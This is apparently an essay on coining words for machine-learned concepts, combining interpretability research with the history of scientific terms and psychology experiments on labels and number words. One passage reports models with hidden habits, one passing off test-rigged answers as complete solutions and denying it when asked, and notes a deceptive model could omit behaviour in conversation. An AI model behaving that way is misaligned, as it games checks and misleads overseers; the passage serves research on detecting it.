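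*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds on the same method to describe the difference in weights between a fine-tuned model and the original. A neologism is a simpler case to study because the difference is just one new row. Nobody seems to have trained an adapter to describe new words, but the same method should apply. Researchers would train many words for known concepts, teach the model to describe them, and then ask about a word whose meaning they didn't know.

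### A model that teaches its concepts

Readers can't ask questions of a written description. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose a kind of conversation instead, which they call agentic interpretability. A language model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it over many turns, while keeping track of what that person knows and where they are confused. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which study the parts inside the network.

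Their main illustration extends the chess study. They imagine a language model with AlphaZero's abilities and a word, "super_chess_37", for a concept that no player has. The model talks with a player and learns, for example, that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then designs puzzles just beyond the player's ability and explains the idea in steps while the player asks questions, which is help the grandmasters did not have.

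Kim and colleagues suggest testing such lessons by checking whether the person can predict the concept in new cases. They describe a concept as a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as a chess position, and returns a value, such as whether the concept is present. The learner sees *x* and guesses *f*(*x*), and the score is how often the guess is right. During the lesson, the model can set similar quizzes to find gaps in the learner's understanding. If nobody can look up the true value of *f*(*x*), Kim and colleagues would instead use practical results, such as whether a player's rating goes up.

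This would fill a gap in the grandmaster study, where nobody had to sort positions by whether they showed the concept. It would also test whether a description helps people predict the model's answers, which plug-in evaluation doesn't measure. "Lack" has some effect on Gemma, but a person who knew only that word would probably struggle to predict how Gemma's answers would look. "Detailed" tells a person roughly what to expect from the new word for long answers, but it barely affects Gemma. A good description should pass both tests.

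Kim and colleagues expect two difficulties. Models often don't know why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can form correct sentences without being able to state the grammar. Kim and colleagues hope that a model and a person could work out the reasons together, with the person posing test cases. Conversations also vary from one learner to the next, which makes experiments hard to repeat and leaves no fixed result for others to check. For this, they suggest that the model write a summary at the end, like meeting notes.

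They also concede that the approach may not suit an uncooperative or deceptive model. A conversation can leave out important behaviour, and a deceptive model would choose what to leave out. They think methods that inspect the network directly may be a better fit for high-stakes safety work. Evidence from Shenoy and colleagues supports this. They examined two models with hidden habits, one of which was to pass off answers rigged for specific tests as complete solutions. Neither model ever admitted its habit when asked directly, but with the adapter they did so in about a quarter of replies.

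Kim and colleagues think conversation could still help if researchers altered the model's internals while talking to it, as neurosurgeons talk to awake patients during surgery. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see and change. This is plausible, but it is only a proposal.

The paper reports no experiments with people, and its examples are hypothetical. The nearest evidence comes from the planning game with the tutoring program, but that program followed fixed rules and taught a strategy that many people found on their own.

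Lessons with people are slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as the learners while developing the method, then testing it with people. The story of "lack" shows the risk. If one model described its new word as "lack" and another model played the pupil, the lesson might succeed without anyone noticing that a person couldn't follow it.

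## How the sciences have introduced new terms

Scientists left letters, papers and textbooks, so historians can follow a new term for decades and see whether other people took it up. None of the experiments with chess players or language models lasted long enough to show that. For each term, it helps to ask what people had before the word, who chose it, what fixed its meaning, and how the meaning later changed.

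### Oxygen and caloric

Eighteenth-century chemists inherited names such as "oil of vitriol", "butter of antimony" and "Epsom salt", which described what a substance looked like or where it came from. In 1787 four French chemists, Guyton de Morveau, Lavoisier, Berthollet and Fourcroy, published *Méthode de nomenclature chimique*, a plan for naming substances by their composition. They renamed oil of vitriol sulfuric acid and called its salts sulfates. They called a related acid with less oxygen sulfurous acid, and its salts sulfites. Anyone who learned the endings could work out roughly what was in a substance they had never seen. Chemists still use many of these endings.

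The plan's names also reflected Lavoisier's theories. Joseph Priestley had isolated the gas that makes things burn in 1774 and called it "dephlogisticated air", after phlogiston, a substance chemists thought burning things gave off. Lavoisier believed that every acid contained the gas, so he named it oxygen, from Greek words meaning "acid" and "producing". But in 1810 Humphry Davy concluded that the acid that chemists made from sea salt, now called hydrochloric acid, contains no oxygen. He named one of the elements it does contain chlorine, after its pale green colour, and deliberately chose a name that no later theory could make false.

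Chemists gave up Lavoisier's theory of acids but kept his word "oxygen", which means "acid-former". They could do this because they recognised oxygen by how to make it and how it behaves, and neither depended on the theory. The German word, *Sauerstoff*, means "acid substance" and reflects the same mistake.

The 1787 plan also included "caloric", a word for heat, which Lavoisier took to be a weightless substance that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. By the 1850s physicists had concluded that heat is a form of energy, and "caloric" went out of use. The word "oxygen" survived the failure of the theory of acids because there was still a gas for it to name, but the failure of the theory of heat left nothing that fitted "caloric" closely enough.

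### Anode, cathode and ion

In the early 1830s, Michael Faraday was splitting liquids into their components by passing electric currents through them, and he wanted terms that would not commit anyone to a theory. People called the places where the current entered and left the liquid "poles", which suggested that they attracted the components as a magnet attracts iron. Faraday thought the forces acted throughout the liquid. He also didn't want his terms to depend on what an electric current was, because nobody knew.

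Michael Faraday's doctor, Whitlock Nicholl, helped him with some of his terms for electrolysis. For the two electrodes, Faraday tried pairs such as "eisode" and "exode" (way in and way out) and "eastode" and "westode". In April 1834 he asked William Whewell, the Cambridge scholar who had recently coined "scientist", for advice. Whewell proposed "anode" and "cathode", from the Greek for "way up" and "way down".

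These names are based on a comparison with the Earth. Physicists then explained the Earth's magnetism by currents that circled it from east to west. If the liquid were placed so that its own current ran the same way, the current would enter at the east, where the sun rises, and leave at the west, where it sets. The anode is therefore the place where the current enters the liquid, whatever a current turns out to be. Nobody had to redefine "anode" after 1897, when J. J. Thomson found that the particles that carry a current in a wire, now called electrons, are negative and so travel opposite to the direction physicists had assigned to the current.

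Whewell also supplied "ion", from the Greek for "going", for the components that travelled to the electrodes, with "anion" for those that went to the anode and "cation" for those that went to the cathode. The meaning of "ion" did change. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius argued that salts split into charged particles as soon as they dissolve, with or without a current. "Ion" came to mean any atom or group of atoms with an electric charge, whether or not it is moving.

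Faraday wrote to Whewell in May that some colleagues had objected strongly to the new words, but dropped their objections when he held up "the shield of your authority". The words were well chosen, but they still needed a well-known sponsor at the start.

### A name for heat divided by temperature

In 1865 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius, in *Ueber verschiedene für die Anwendung bequeme Formen der Hauptgleichungen der mechanischen Wärmetheorie*, gave the name "entropy" to a quantity that he had been working with for eleven years. In 1854 he had used heat divided by absolute temperature to compare different changes involving heat, and called the result the "equivalence value" of a change. The 1865 definition is

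dS = dQ/T

Here *S* is a body's entropy, *T* is its absolute temperature, and dQ is a small amount of heat that the body takes in reversibly, meaning that the slightest change in conditions would send the heat back.

For example, suppose 1,000 joules of heat pass from a body at 400 kelvin (127°C) to another at 300 kelvin (27°C), both so large that their temperatures hardly change. The hot body loses 1,000/400 = 2.50 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold body gains 1,000/300 = 3.33, so total entropy rises by 0.83 joules per kelvin, although the amount of energy stays the same. Heat never flows the other way by itself, since that would lower total entropy. Clausius summed up the two laws of thermodynamics by stating that the energy of the universe is constant and its entropy tends towards a maximum.

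Clausius wrote that he could have called *S* the body's "transformation content", but he thought important quantities should have names from ancient languages, because such names could pass unchanged into all the modern ones. He built "entropy" from the Greek *tropē*, a transformation, and deliberately made it look like "energy" because the two quantities were so closely related. He had taken "energy" from William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, as a name for another of his quantities.

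Kubo (1976) records that the Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes introduced "enthalpy", from a Greek verb for warming, in 1909 as a name for a quantity that the American physicist Willard Gibbs had called the heat function.

### What British readers did with the word

Clausius had defined entropy with an exact formula, but other people still used the word for something else. In his 1868 textbook *Sketch of Thermodynamics*, Tait, a physicist in Edinburgh and a close ally of Thomson, called "entropy" an excellent word but thought Clausius had attached it to the opposite of the idea people most wanted to express. Tait wanted a term for how much of a body's heat could still do work, so he used "entropy" for that and wrote that the entropy of the universe tends to zero.

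The two senses differ in units as well as direction. In Tait's formula, the share of heat at temperature *T* that can do work is (T − T₀)/T, where T₀ is the lowest temperature available. If T₀ is 300 kelvin, the 1,000 joules in the example could have done 1,000 × (400 − 300)/400 = 250 joules of work before they left the hot body, but can do none once they reach the cold one. Tait's entropy therefore falls by 250 joules, while Clausius's rises by 0.83 joules per kelvin. Multiplying that rise by 300 kelvin gives the 250 joules, so the two quantities carry nearly the same information here, and each would have been worth naming.

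James Clerk Maxwell followed Tait's definition of entropy in the first edition of his *Theory of Heat* (1871). After reading Gibbs, he went back to Clausius's definition, and in a footnote to a later edition he admitted to "introducing great confusion into the language of thermodynamics". In 1885, ten years after the correction, the Cambridge chemist George Downing Liveing avoided the word "entropy" in a book on chemical equilibrium because he feared that students would still know it in Maxwell's earlier sense.

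National rivalry made matters worse. In the preface to his second edition, dated November 1877, Tait rejected Clausius's charge that he had written the book to claim the theory of heat for Britain, though he kept an earlier admission that his view might be "somewhat too British". In the same edition, he still asked for a word for the availability of heat for work. Engineers got one in 1956, when Zoran Rant coined "exergy" for a closely related quantity.

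Clausius did little to promote his word "entropy". He usually removed the quantity from his calculations as soon as he could and went back to heat and work. Gibbs made it central in the 1870s by combining the first and second laws of thermodynamics in one equation and using it to work out when mixtures and chemical reactions settle into equilibrium. The Scottish engineer William Rankine had arrived at the same quantity independently and called it the "thermodynamic function", a name that is accurate but would fit almost any quantity in the subject.

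### Disgregation

In 1862 Clausius introduced another term in the same theory, "disgregation", which hardly anyone now knows. It meant how widely the particles of a body are dispersed. A liquid has more of it than a solid, and a vapour more than a liquid. He held that a body's entropy was the sum of its disgregation and a part that came from the heat it contained.

Clausius coined the word disgregation from a classical root. The historian Martin Klein thought that Clausius regarded it as the more fundamental idea and entropy as a convenient summary. In an 1867 lecture on the second law, Clausius relied on disgregation throughout and brought in entropy only at the end. August Horstmann, who first applied entropy to chemical equilibrium, also based much of his argument on disgregation, and Gibbs wrote favourably of the concept.

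Pellegrino, Ghibaudi and Cerruti (2015), in *Clausius' Disgregation*, suggest why physicists dropped the concept of disgregation. It belonged to a particular picture of the particles inside a body, and nobody could measure it, whereas physicists could find a change in entropy by measuring heat and temperature. When better models of matter replaced that picture, disgregation had no other support, and the statistical theory of entropy took over its role. The paper also reports the physicist Harvey Leff's suggestion that disgregation led Clausius to a wrong result about specific heats, after which he deleted the concept from the second edition of his book.

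Another of Clausius's coinages, "ergon", meant work measured in units of heat. He needed it because people then measured heat and work in different units. Physicists now use joules for both, so they no longer need the word.

The comparison is unusually informative because the same physicist coined all three words within a few years and took them all from Greek or Latin. Other people kept only the one that stood for something they could measure and continued to need.

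### Entropy without heat

In 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon used "entropy" for a quantity that has nothing directly to do with heat. He wanted a measure of how uncertain someone is about a message before it arrives. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to guess.

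Shannon listed three properties that any such measure should have, and proved that only this formula, up to a choice of unit, has them all. One is that when a choice is made in two stages, the total uncertainty should be the uncertainty of the first stage plus that of the second, weighted by how often the second stage occurs. But he wrote that the real justification for his definitions would lie in their consequences. One consequence was a limit on how far a message can be compressed without losing information.

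Claude Shannon called his measure of uncertainty "entropy" because its formula matches one in statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat by the motion of particles. According to a popular anecdote, the mathematician John von Neumann suggested the name. The web page *no one knows entropy* reproduces the best-known version, from a 1971 article by Myron Tribus and Edward McIrvine. Tribus recalled Shannon saying in 1961 that von Neumann had recommended the word partly because nobody knew what entropy really was, so Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate.

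Shannon later denied the story. In an interview published in Price (1984), he told the engineer Robert Price that he was "quite sure" no such exchange had taken place. Price pointed out that Shannon had already used "entropy" in a 1945 report on cryptography, and didn't believe that Shannon had been in contact with von Neumann at that time. The report is the strongest evidence against the story because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory, though it can't settle where Shannon first got the idea.

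Physicists still disagree about whether Clausius and Shannon named the same thing. Some think the two quantities share only a formula. Others treat physical entropy as the information missing about the exact state of a body's particles. On that view, 1 bit corresponds to about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin, and the 0.83 joules per kelvin in the example would be about 9 × 10²² bits. An engineer can measure the entropy of a text without settling the question, because Shannon's formula specifies what to calculate.

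### Spin

Physicists proposed the property now called "spin" before they had that word for it. By the mid-1920s they described each electron in an atom with three quantum numbers, which take only certain values, but these didn't explain the light that atoms gave off in magnetic fields. Wolfgang Pauli proposed that the electron had a further property with two possible values, which he described as a "two-valuedness" that could not be pictured in classical physics.

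In 1925, George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit, two young physicists in Leiden, identified the electron's fourth quantum number with its rotation. They reasoned that if each of the other quantum numbers corresponded to a way the electron could move, the fourth should too. Uhlenbeck recalls in *Fifty Years of Spin* that he couldn't decide between physics and history at the time, and that Goudsmit hadn't taken his mechanics exam. In his 1971 lecture *The discovery of the electron spin*, Goudsmit credited chance and the guidance of their supervisor, Paul Ehrenfest. Ralph Kronig had the same idea earlier in 1925, but Wolfgang Pauli discouraged him and he didn't publish it.

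According to Leiden University's *Discovery of electron spin*, the short paper is dated 17 October 1925. The day before, Ehrenfest had written to Hendrik Lorentz, the leading Dutch physicist, asking for an appointment to discuss his students' "very witty idea". Lorentz objected that the electron's surface would have to move faster than light.

A rough calculation shows the problem. A solid ball with mass *m*, radius *r* and surface speed *v* at its equator has angular momentum (a measure of the amount of rotation) equal to

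L = (2/5) m r v

The electron's spin can't be literal rotation, because its surface would have to move faster than light. Its angular momentum along any direction is about 5.3 × 10⁻³⁵ joule-seconds, and its mass is 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kilograms. Physicists then estimated its radius from its charge and mass at about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres. If the electron were a solid ball of that size, its equator would move at about 5 × 10¹⁰ metres per second, or 170 times the speed of light. Other assumptions about its shape change the figure, but the speed is still faster than light. Uhlenbeck wanted to withdraw the paper in which he and Goudsmit had proposed spin, but Ehrenfest had already sent it off, and remarked that the two were young enough to be allowed a stupidity.

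Physicists kept the idea because it worked in calculations. In 1926 Uhlenbeck and Goudsmit used it to explain details of atomic spectra in a letter to *Nature*, *Spinning Electrons and the Structure of Spectra*. An electron moving through the electric field of a nucleus behaves as if it were in a magnetic field. If the electron is itself a small magnet, its energy depends on which way it points, so one line in the spectrum can split into two. The splitting they predicted was at first twice the observed size. That year Llewellyn Thomas corrected the error by including an effect of relativity they had left out. In 1928 Paul Dirac wrote an equation for the electron that implied spin without assuming a rotating ball.

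Physicists kept the word "spin" after they stopped picturing the electron as a spinning ball. The word was still useful because spin is angular momentum. Reversing the magnetisation of a hanging iron rod makes the rod turn slightly, because the rod takes up the angular momentum that its electrons lose. But nobody can speed up or slow down an electron's spin, and it takes two full turns, rather than one, to restore an electron's quantum state. Physicists later used "isospin" for a property of protons and neutrons that involves no rotation in space, because it has the same mathematics as spin.

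Most textbooks now tell students that electrons do not literally rotate, but some physicists and philosophers disagree. Hans Ohanian argued in *What Is Spin?* (1986) that spin comes from a circulating flow of energy in the electron's field. Charles Sebens developed a similar view in *How Electrons Spin* (2019). He argues that the electron's mass and charge are spread over a region more than a hundred times wider than the old estimate, so they can circulate without moving faster than light. He also explains why the electron's magnetism is twice as strong as that of an ordinary rotating charge, because its charge circulates twice as fast as its mass.

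The argument answers Lorentz's objection, but it depends on treating the electron as a spread-out classical field, which many physicists regard as only a step towards the full quantum theory. Both sides use the same value for spin and the same equations, so they can agree on every measurement while disagreeing about whether anything is rotating.

### How a term gets its meaning

Saul Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, and Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), argued that an initial naming can fix what a scientific term refers to. Someone points to a sample, or describes it well enough to single it out, and gives it a name. Later speakers learn the name from earlier ones and go on referring to the same thing, even if most of what they believe about it is false. Putnam added that ordinary speakers can rely on experts to tell which samples the name applies to.

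"Oxygen" fits this account well. Lavoisier was wrong about acids, but he was still referring to the gas that chemists now call oxygen. "Caloric" is an example of a name that referred to nothing. The account also covers "spin", if physicists were naming whatever produced the two values rather than a rotating ball.

A sample belongs to many kinds at once. A flask of oxygen is also a sample of gas, of matter and of things that keep a candle burning, so pointing to it alone doesn't settle which kind the name covers. The problem is worse for the chess puzzles that Schut and colleagues used as prototypes. A name for what the positions have in common would be ambiguous until someone could say which common feature it meant, or show this by sorting new positions.

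Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science and author of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, argued that students learn what "force" and "mass" mean by working through exemplary problems, such as a pendulum or a ball on a slope, rather than by memorising definitions. They learn such terms in clusters, since nobody can apply "force" in Newton's sense without "mass" and "acceleration". In an essay from the 1970s, Kuhn described a boy called Johnny who learns to tell swans, geese and ducks apart on a walk with his father. His father points out some birds, then corrects Johnny when he tries for himself. By the end of the walk, Johnny can sort the birds without a rule that he could state.

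Kuhn's account fits "entropy" better. Maxwell had a definition and still misused the word until he saw how Gibbs used it to solve problems. The term also makes sense only together with heat, temperature and reversibility. Tait made the kind of mistake Kuhn's account would predict, because he knew these related terms but connected entropy to them differently.

A new term can need both accounts because they answer different questions. Kripke and Putnam explain how people who disagree can still talk about the same thing, while Kuhn explains how they come to apply a word in the same way. A researcher can precisely name a vector in AlphaZero, or a new row in a language model's embedding table, because it is a definite list of numbers. But a person gets no practice in using the name from the numbers alone. The grandmasters studied examples but, unlike Kuhn's Johnny, never practised sorting them.

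### What a new term seems to need

The terms that lasted came with a way for other people to apply them. Anyone who knew the direction of a current could find the anode, and anyone with a thermometer and a means of measuring heat could work out a change in entropy. By this standard, the new chess concepts are at present closer to disgregation, because their scores are exact in principle but outsiders can't calculate them without AlphaZero's unreleased network. A word trained into an open model such as Gemma is easier for others to apply, because researchers can share the word's new embedding row along with the model.

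A term also has to make it easier for other people to do work they want to do. Gibbs and the chemists after him needed entropy for their calculations, and their use of it mattered more than Clausius's reasons for the name. Terms for related things can support one another too, as "anode", "cathode", "anion" and "cation" did, which is a reason to be cautious about naming a single machine concept by itself.

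The literal sense of a word seems to matter less than people who coin words expect. People use "oxygen", "ion" and "spin" correctly without believing what the words originally implied. A misleading name still hinders readers at first, when they have little else to go on. An odd label such as "lack", which Gemma offered for its single-sentence answers, could therefore still work, but it would fail if people had no other way to find out which answers it covered.

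These lessons all come from a biased sample. Historians write about "entropy" because it survived, while most failed coinages left little trace. Even if successful terms usually have Greek or Latin roots and a famous sponsor, we can't conclude that these features helped unless failed terms had them less often. "Disgregation" and "ergon" had both and still failed. The sample also overrepresents physics and chemistry, where a formula or an experiment can fix a term's meaning. This is seldom possible for words planned for everyday language.

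Some comparisons reduce the bias. "Entropy" and "thermodynamic function" named the same quantity, so comparing their fates may tell us something about the effect of names. Comparing "entropy" with "disgregation", a different concept named by the same person, tells us more about the effect of concepts. Each comparison involves only one pair of terms, so either result could be an accident. A better study would take every term that a group proposed at one time, such as the full list in the 1787 *Méthode*, and count how many were still in use a century later.

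## Whether a lexical gap can be closed on purpose

Someone who coins a word for a machine concept usually wants it to help learners grasp or use the concept, and wants other people to start using the word. Either can happen without the other. A student may benefit from a private nickname, and a profession may adopt a word that many of its members misapply, as British physicists did with "entropy". Psychologists have tested the effect on learners in experiments. The evidence on adoption comes from companies and governments that planned new words, from counts of new words in large collections of text, and from a dispute among philosophers about whether anyone controls what a word means.

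### Learning to sort aliens

Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007), in *Language Is Not Just for Talking*, asked students to learn to tell apart two kinds of computer-drawn alien. One kind had a flatter base and a faint ridge on its head, and the other had a rounder base and a smoother head. On each turn an alien appeared, the student moved a small explorer towards or away from it, and a bell or buzzer showed whether the choice was right. Some students then saw a nonsense word, "leebish" or "grecious", that matched the alien's kind. The bell or buzzer had already revealed the kind, so the word added no information. Students who saw the words still learned faster over nine rounds of 16 aliens.

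A follow-up with 75 students tested whether any extra cue would help as much as a word. Some students read the word and some heard it. Others saw the alien move up or down to show which side of the planet it lived on, and the rest got no extra cue. Both groups with words learned faster than the others, while the movement didn't help. So the benefit seemed to come from having a name, not just from having one more thing to associate with each kind.

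The follow-up has not held up well. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, repeated it online with 76 adults and the same pictures. These are the average differences in accuracy from the group with no extra cue:

| Extra cue | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Spoken word | +4.6 |
| Movement | −2.2 |
| Written word | −3.9 |

The two groups with words were together only about 1.5 points ahead of the two without, and their accuracy didn't rise any faster from round to round. In *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning?*, Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams (2026) describe the result as a failure to replicate the original finding.

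Kaicher does report a statistically significant overall difference between the four groups, but the analysis treats each person's nine round scores as if they came from nine different people, which makes differences between groups look more certain than they are. If labels had no effect on the shape of the learning curves, the published figures imply that the standard error of a gap between two groups is about 5 points, not 2. Even the largest gap, 8.5 points between spoken and written words, could then easily be chance. The same mistake made the test of learning speed less sensitive, so the replication can't rule out a modest benefit. Its participants were also older than the original students, with an average age of about 44, and did worse overall.

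Brojde, Porter and Colunga (2011), in *Words can slow down category learning*, found that words can also hurt people's learning, as they did when the categories differed in brightness. They propose that a word directs attention to whatever has distinguished named things in the past, which for objects is often shape. *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning* turns a similar idea into a computer model, in which a label changes what kind of category the learner expects. The label speeds up learning if that expectation is right and slows it down if it is wrong. The aliens differed in shape, so this account can explain why names might have helped with them.

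A category is also easier to learn when people already have words for its features, as Zettersten and Lupyan found in *Finding categories through words*. People can more easily notice that all the members are red than that they share a shade nobody has a word for. For machine concepts, having words for the features may matter more than having a name for the whole category. A chess player can describe a pawn on h6 and look for it in other positions, but AlphaZero's vectors combine activations that don't correspond to any named feature.

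Brain imaging provides some contrary evidence. *The language network is not engaged in object categorization* reports that the brain areas that process language are not involved when people sort familiar objects. This doesn't directly contradict the alien experiment, because people may still use words while learning a new category and stop needing them later. But it suggests that someone who has thoroughly learned a concept could apply it without its name, much as strong Go players use intuitions they can't put into words.

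### Matching without counting

The alien experiments tested names for categories people could see. Number words are a better test of whether people need a word for something they can't see directly, because a pile of seven objects looks much like a pile of eight.

The Pirahã, a people of about 700 in the Brazilian Amazon, speak a language with no exact number words. Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) showed this in *Number as a cognitive technology* by asking speakers to describe sets of spools of thread. When the researchers started with one spool and added more, everybody called the single spool *hói*, which looked like a word for "one". But when they started with ten and took spools away, people used *hói* for as many as six, so it seems to mean something like "few".

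Earlier, the psychologist Peter Gordon had asked Pirahã speakers to lay out as many objects as he did. They made more mistakes as the number grew, even when they only had to put one of their objects next to each of his. This suggested that people without number words have no idea of exact quantity.

Frank and colleagues repeated the tasks with 14 adults, who had to match spools of thread with rubber balloons. Nine of them also did the last task in the table.

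| How the researcher presented the spools | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In a line, with the balloons alongside | 54 of 56 |
| In a line with uneven gaps | 50 of 56 |
| In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a line, then hidden | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one at a time into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

The participants nearly always succeeded when they could pair each balloon with a spool. They understood that one balloon too many was a mistake, although they had no word for the number they were matching. They did much worse when they had to transfer the quantity across space or remember it. Their errors on these tasks grew in proportion to the size of the set, as happens when people estimate. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words are a tool for keeping track of exact quantities, not the source of the idea.

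Another study got a different result on the easiest task. Caleb Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, reports that he and Keren Madora tested 14 other Pirahã adults with the same materials, and only 32 of 56 answers were correct when the spools stayed in view. He thinks the difference may be due to number words that Madora, a linguist, had invented and taught in the village that Frank and colleagues visited. She said that people who learned the words got better at the tasks.

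If he is right, this is the closest anyone on record has come to closing a lexical gap on purpose and measuring the effect. But number words should help most when the spools are hidden or point away from the participant, and on both of those tasks the two groups got the same score, 24 of 56. Madora had also given people practice at matching quantities, which could have helped with the easiest task whether or not they remembered the words.

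The MIT laboratory behind the 2008 study replies similarly on its web page, *The relationship between culture and cognition / language*. None of the study's participants knew any counting words, and people who fail a matching task may think an approximate match is good enough. Everett answers that a fluent translator gave the instructions and that the errors followed the pattern of estimation. But people would also estimate if they thought the researcher wanted an estimate, so that pattern doesn't settle the matter.

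A comparison within one population avoids some of these problems. Pitt, Gibson and Piantadosi (2022), in *Exact Number Concepts Are Limited to the Verbal Count Range*, tested 30 adults among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, who vary widely in how high they can count. In a matching task, people switched from exact matching to estimation at or below the highest number they could count to. The researchers take this as clear evidence that language makes large exact numbers possible. However, because the study did not assign number words at random, people who count higher may also have had more schooling or more practice with exact quantities.

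Tools other than words can also work. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes a study of Aboriginal Australian children whose languages have no words for high numbers. They arranged objects in space and did as well on exact number tasks as English-speaking children in Melbourne.

Researchers can also be wrong about where the gaps are. An earlier description of Awetý, another Amazonian language, credited it with five to ten number terms. *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) found that Awetý speakers share a system of exactly 20. In the same study, 12 of them did about as well as 12 Portuguese speakers on number tasks that needed no spoken answer.

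### What a name would add to a lesson

The alien experiments and the number studies lead to different predictions about teaching machine concepts. If a label mainly tells learners what kind of category to look for, a name for one of AlphaZero's plans would help only if it suggested the right kind. A name such as "whole-board play" might make a grandmaster look for moves on both sides of the board and miss whatever else the puzzles have in common. A nonsense name would avoid that mistake, but the replication gives little reason to expect it to help much.

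The number studies suggest that a name helps most when the examples are out of sight. A player looking at AlphaZero's solution is like a Pirahã speaker with the spools still on the table. In a tournament a month later, the player has to recognise the idea from memory, and a name might help. The four grandmasters took their final test soon after the lesson, so a name might have made little difference to their scores even if it would have mattered later.

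The comparison has limits, because a label for a chess concept doesn't come with a procedure for applying it. Number words work because people learn them together with counting, which produces the right word for any set. Someone who memorised the chess label without learning which positions it applies to would be like a child who can recite "one, two, three" but can't hand over three coins when asked.

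Names may help people agree on a category more than they help any one person learn it. In *Mind Melds* (2024), redundant nonsense labels made people's ideas of the categories more alike, even though the participants never talked to each other. The alien experiments didn't test for this effect. Two grandmasters who shared a name for a plan might likewise agree more closely on which positions contain it, even if neither found more of AlphaZero's moves.

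### Words that governments and companies planned

People don't always adopt a useful word when one is available. Everett writes that the Pirahã have been reluctant to adopt borrowed or invented number words and show little interest in most tools that outsiders offer. A fieldworker interviewed in Scientific American's *Don't Count on It* recalls that other villagers shunned a boy of about 11 who had learned to count.

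Speakers of the Pano languages, also in Amazonia, have responded differently to increased trade and contact with outsiders. Most of these languages have established words only for "one" and "two". According to *Making up numbers in Pano languages* (2025), speakers now invent expressions for larger numbers, but these vary from person to person. Speakers also borrow many Spanish numerals, which has an advantage because everyone they trade with already knows the Spanish words.

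Some planned words have succeeded completely. In 1955 IBM's French branch asked Jacques Perret, a professor of Latin at the Sorbonne, for a French name for a new machine. He suggested *ordinateur*, an old word for someone who puts things in order, which a dictionary gave as a description of God. IBM at first wanted to keep the word for its own machines, but *ordinateur* soon became the usual French word for any computer.

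Icelandic has a long tradition of making words from native roots instead of borrowing them. In the 1960s the scholar Sigurður Nordal combined *tala* ("number") and *völva* ("prophetess") into *tölva*, which Icelanders now use for every computer. But even a successful coiner doesn't fully control a word's form. Many Icelanders say *talva*, which fits a more common noun pattern, although language authorities discourage it.

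In January 2013, a French government commission published *mot-dièse* as the official replacement for "hashtag". French civil servants are supposed to use such terms, but few people used this one, and it attracted jokes. People in France had already been writing "hashtag" for years, and critics pointed out that *dièse* means the musical sharp, which is a slightly different sign.

The cases differ more in timing than in the quality of the words. *Ordinateur* and *tölva* were introduced before most people needed a word for computers, so they had no established rival. By 2013 French speakers already had a word for hashtags, which the commission was trying to replace. IBM could also put its word on brochures and machines, whereas the commission could only publish a list.

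Purist traditions don't guarantee success either. Icelanders took up *tölva* for "computer" but generally say *pítsa* for "pizza", despite the proposed alternative *flatbaka*, roughly "flat pie". These examples were chosen because they are famous, so they can't show how often planned words succeed. They do suggest that a researcher who wants to name a machine concept should do it before a misleading nickname becomes common.

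### Predicting which words survive

Allan Metcalf, an American scholar of English, tried to work out why some new words last. He chose five factors, abbreviated FUDGE: frequency of use, unobtrusiveness (the word doesn't look new or clever), diversity of users and situations, generation of other forms and meanings, and endurance of the concept. A word gets 0, 1 or 2 points for each, and Metcalf considered a word with at least 7 points likely to survive. Filling a gap is not one of the factors, and according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Predicting New Words* (2002), Metcalf thought it had little to do with a word's success.

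One of his examples is the Hebrew *hesed*, which covers God's mercy, tenderness and love. English translators have often used "mercy", which loses part of the meaning, yet English speakers have managed without a better word.

Chang and Ahrens, in *Towards a Model for the Prediction of Chinese Novel Verbs*, tested the scale on 77 verbs that were new in Taiwan in 1996 and 1997. They scored the verbs and checked a newspaper archive to see which were still in use in 2006. They predicted that a word would survive if it scored about half of the possible points, rather than Metcalf's 7.

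| Prediction from the FUDGE scale | Survived | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 29 | 4 |
| Failure | 24 | 20 |

The scale was right for 49 of the 77 verbs, or 64 percent. Predicting that every verb would survive would have been right for 53, or 69 percent. Göran Kjellmer's rival scale, which has 13 conditions, was right for 46. Chang and Ahrens then dropped or reweighted some factors and reached about 70 percent, but they made the adjustments using the same verbs, so the improvement may not carry over to other verbs.

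The scale still has some predictive value, since 88 percent of the verbs it favoured survived, compared with 55 percent of the rest. It is harder to use for planning a word, because frequency and diversity are partly results of adoption. A word that many different people already use in many situations has begun to succeed. Of the five factors, a coiner controls unobtrusiveness most directly, but it didn't help to predict which Chinese verbs survived.

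Larger studies have found a bigger role for gaps than Metcalf does. In *From sunblock to softblock*, Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026) compared new words in American books, magazines and newspapers with new words in about 260 million tweets. They used embeddings, which place words with similar uses close together, to find where each new word would have gone before people began to use it. They then compared its neighbourhood with that of an established word of similar length, frequency and meaning. For "softblock", which means blocking and quickly unblocking someone so that they stop following you, the established word was "un-followed".

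New words tended to appear in gaps, where existing words were sparse, and also where the surrounding words were becoming more common. In an earlier study of published writing, growth in the topic mattered more than sparseness, but on Twitter growth may matter less.

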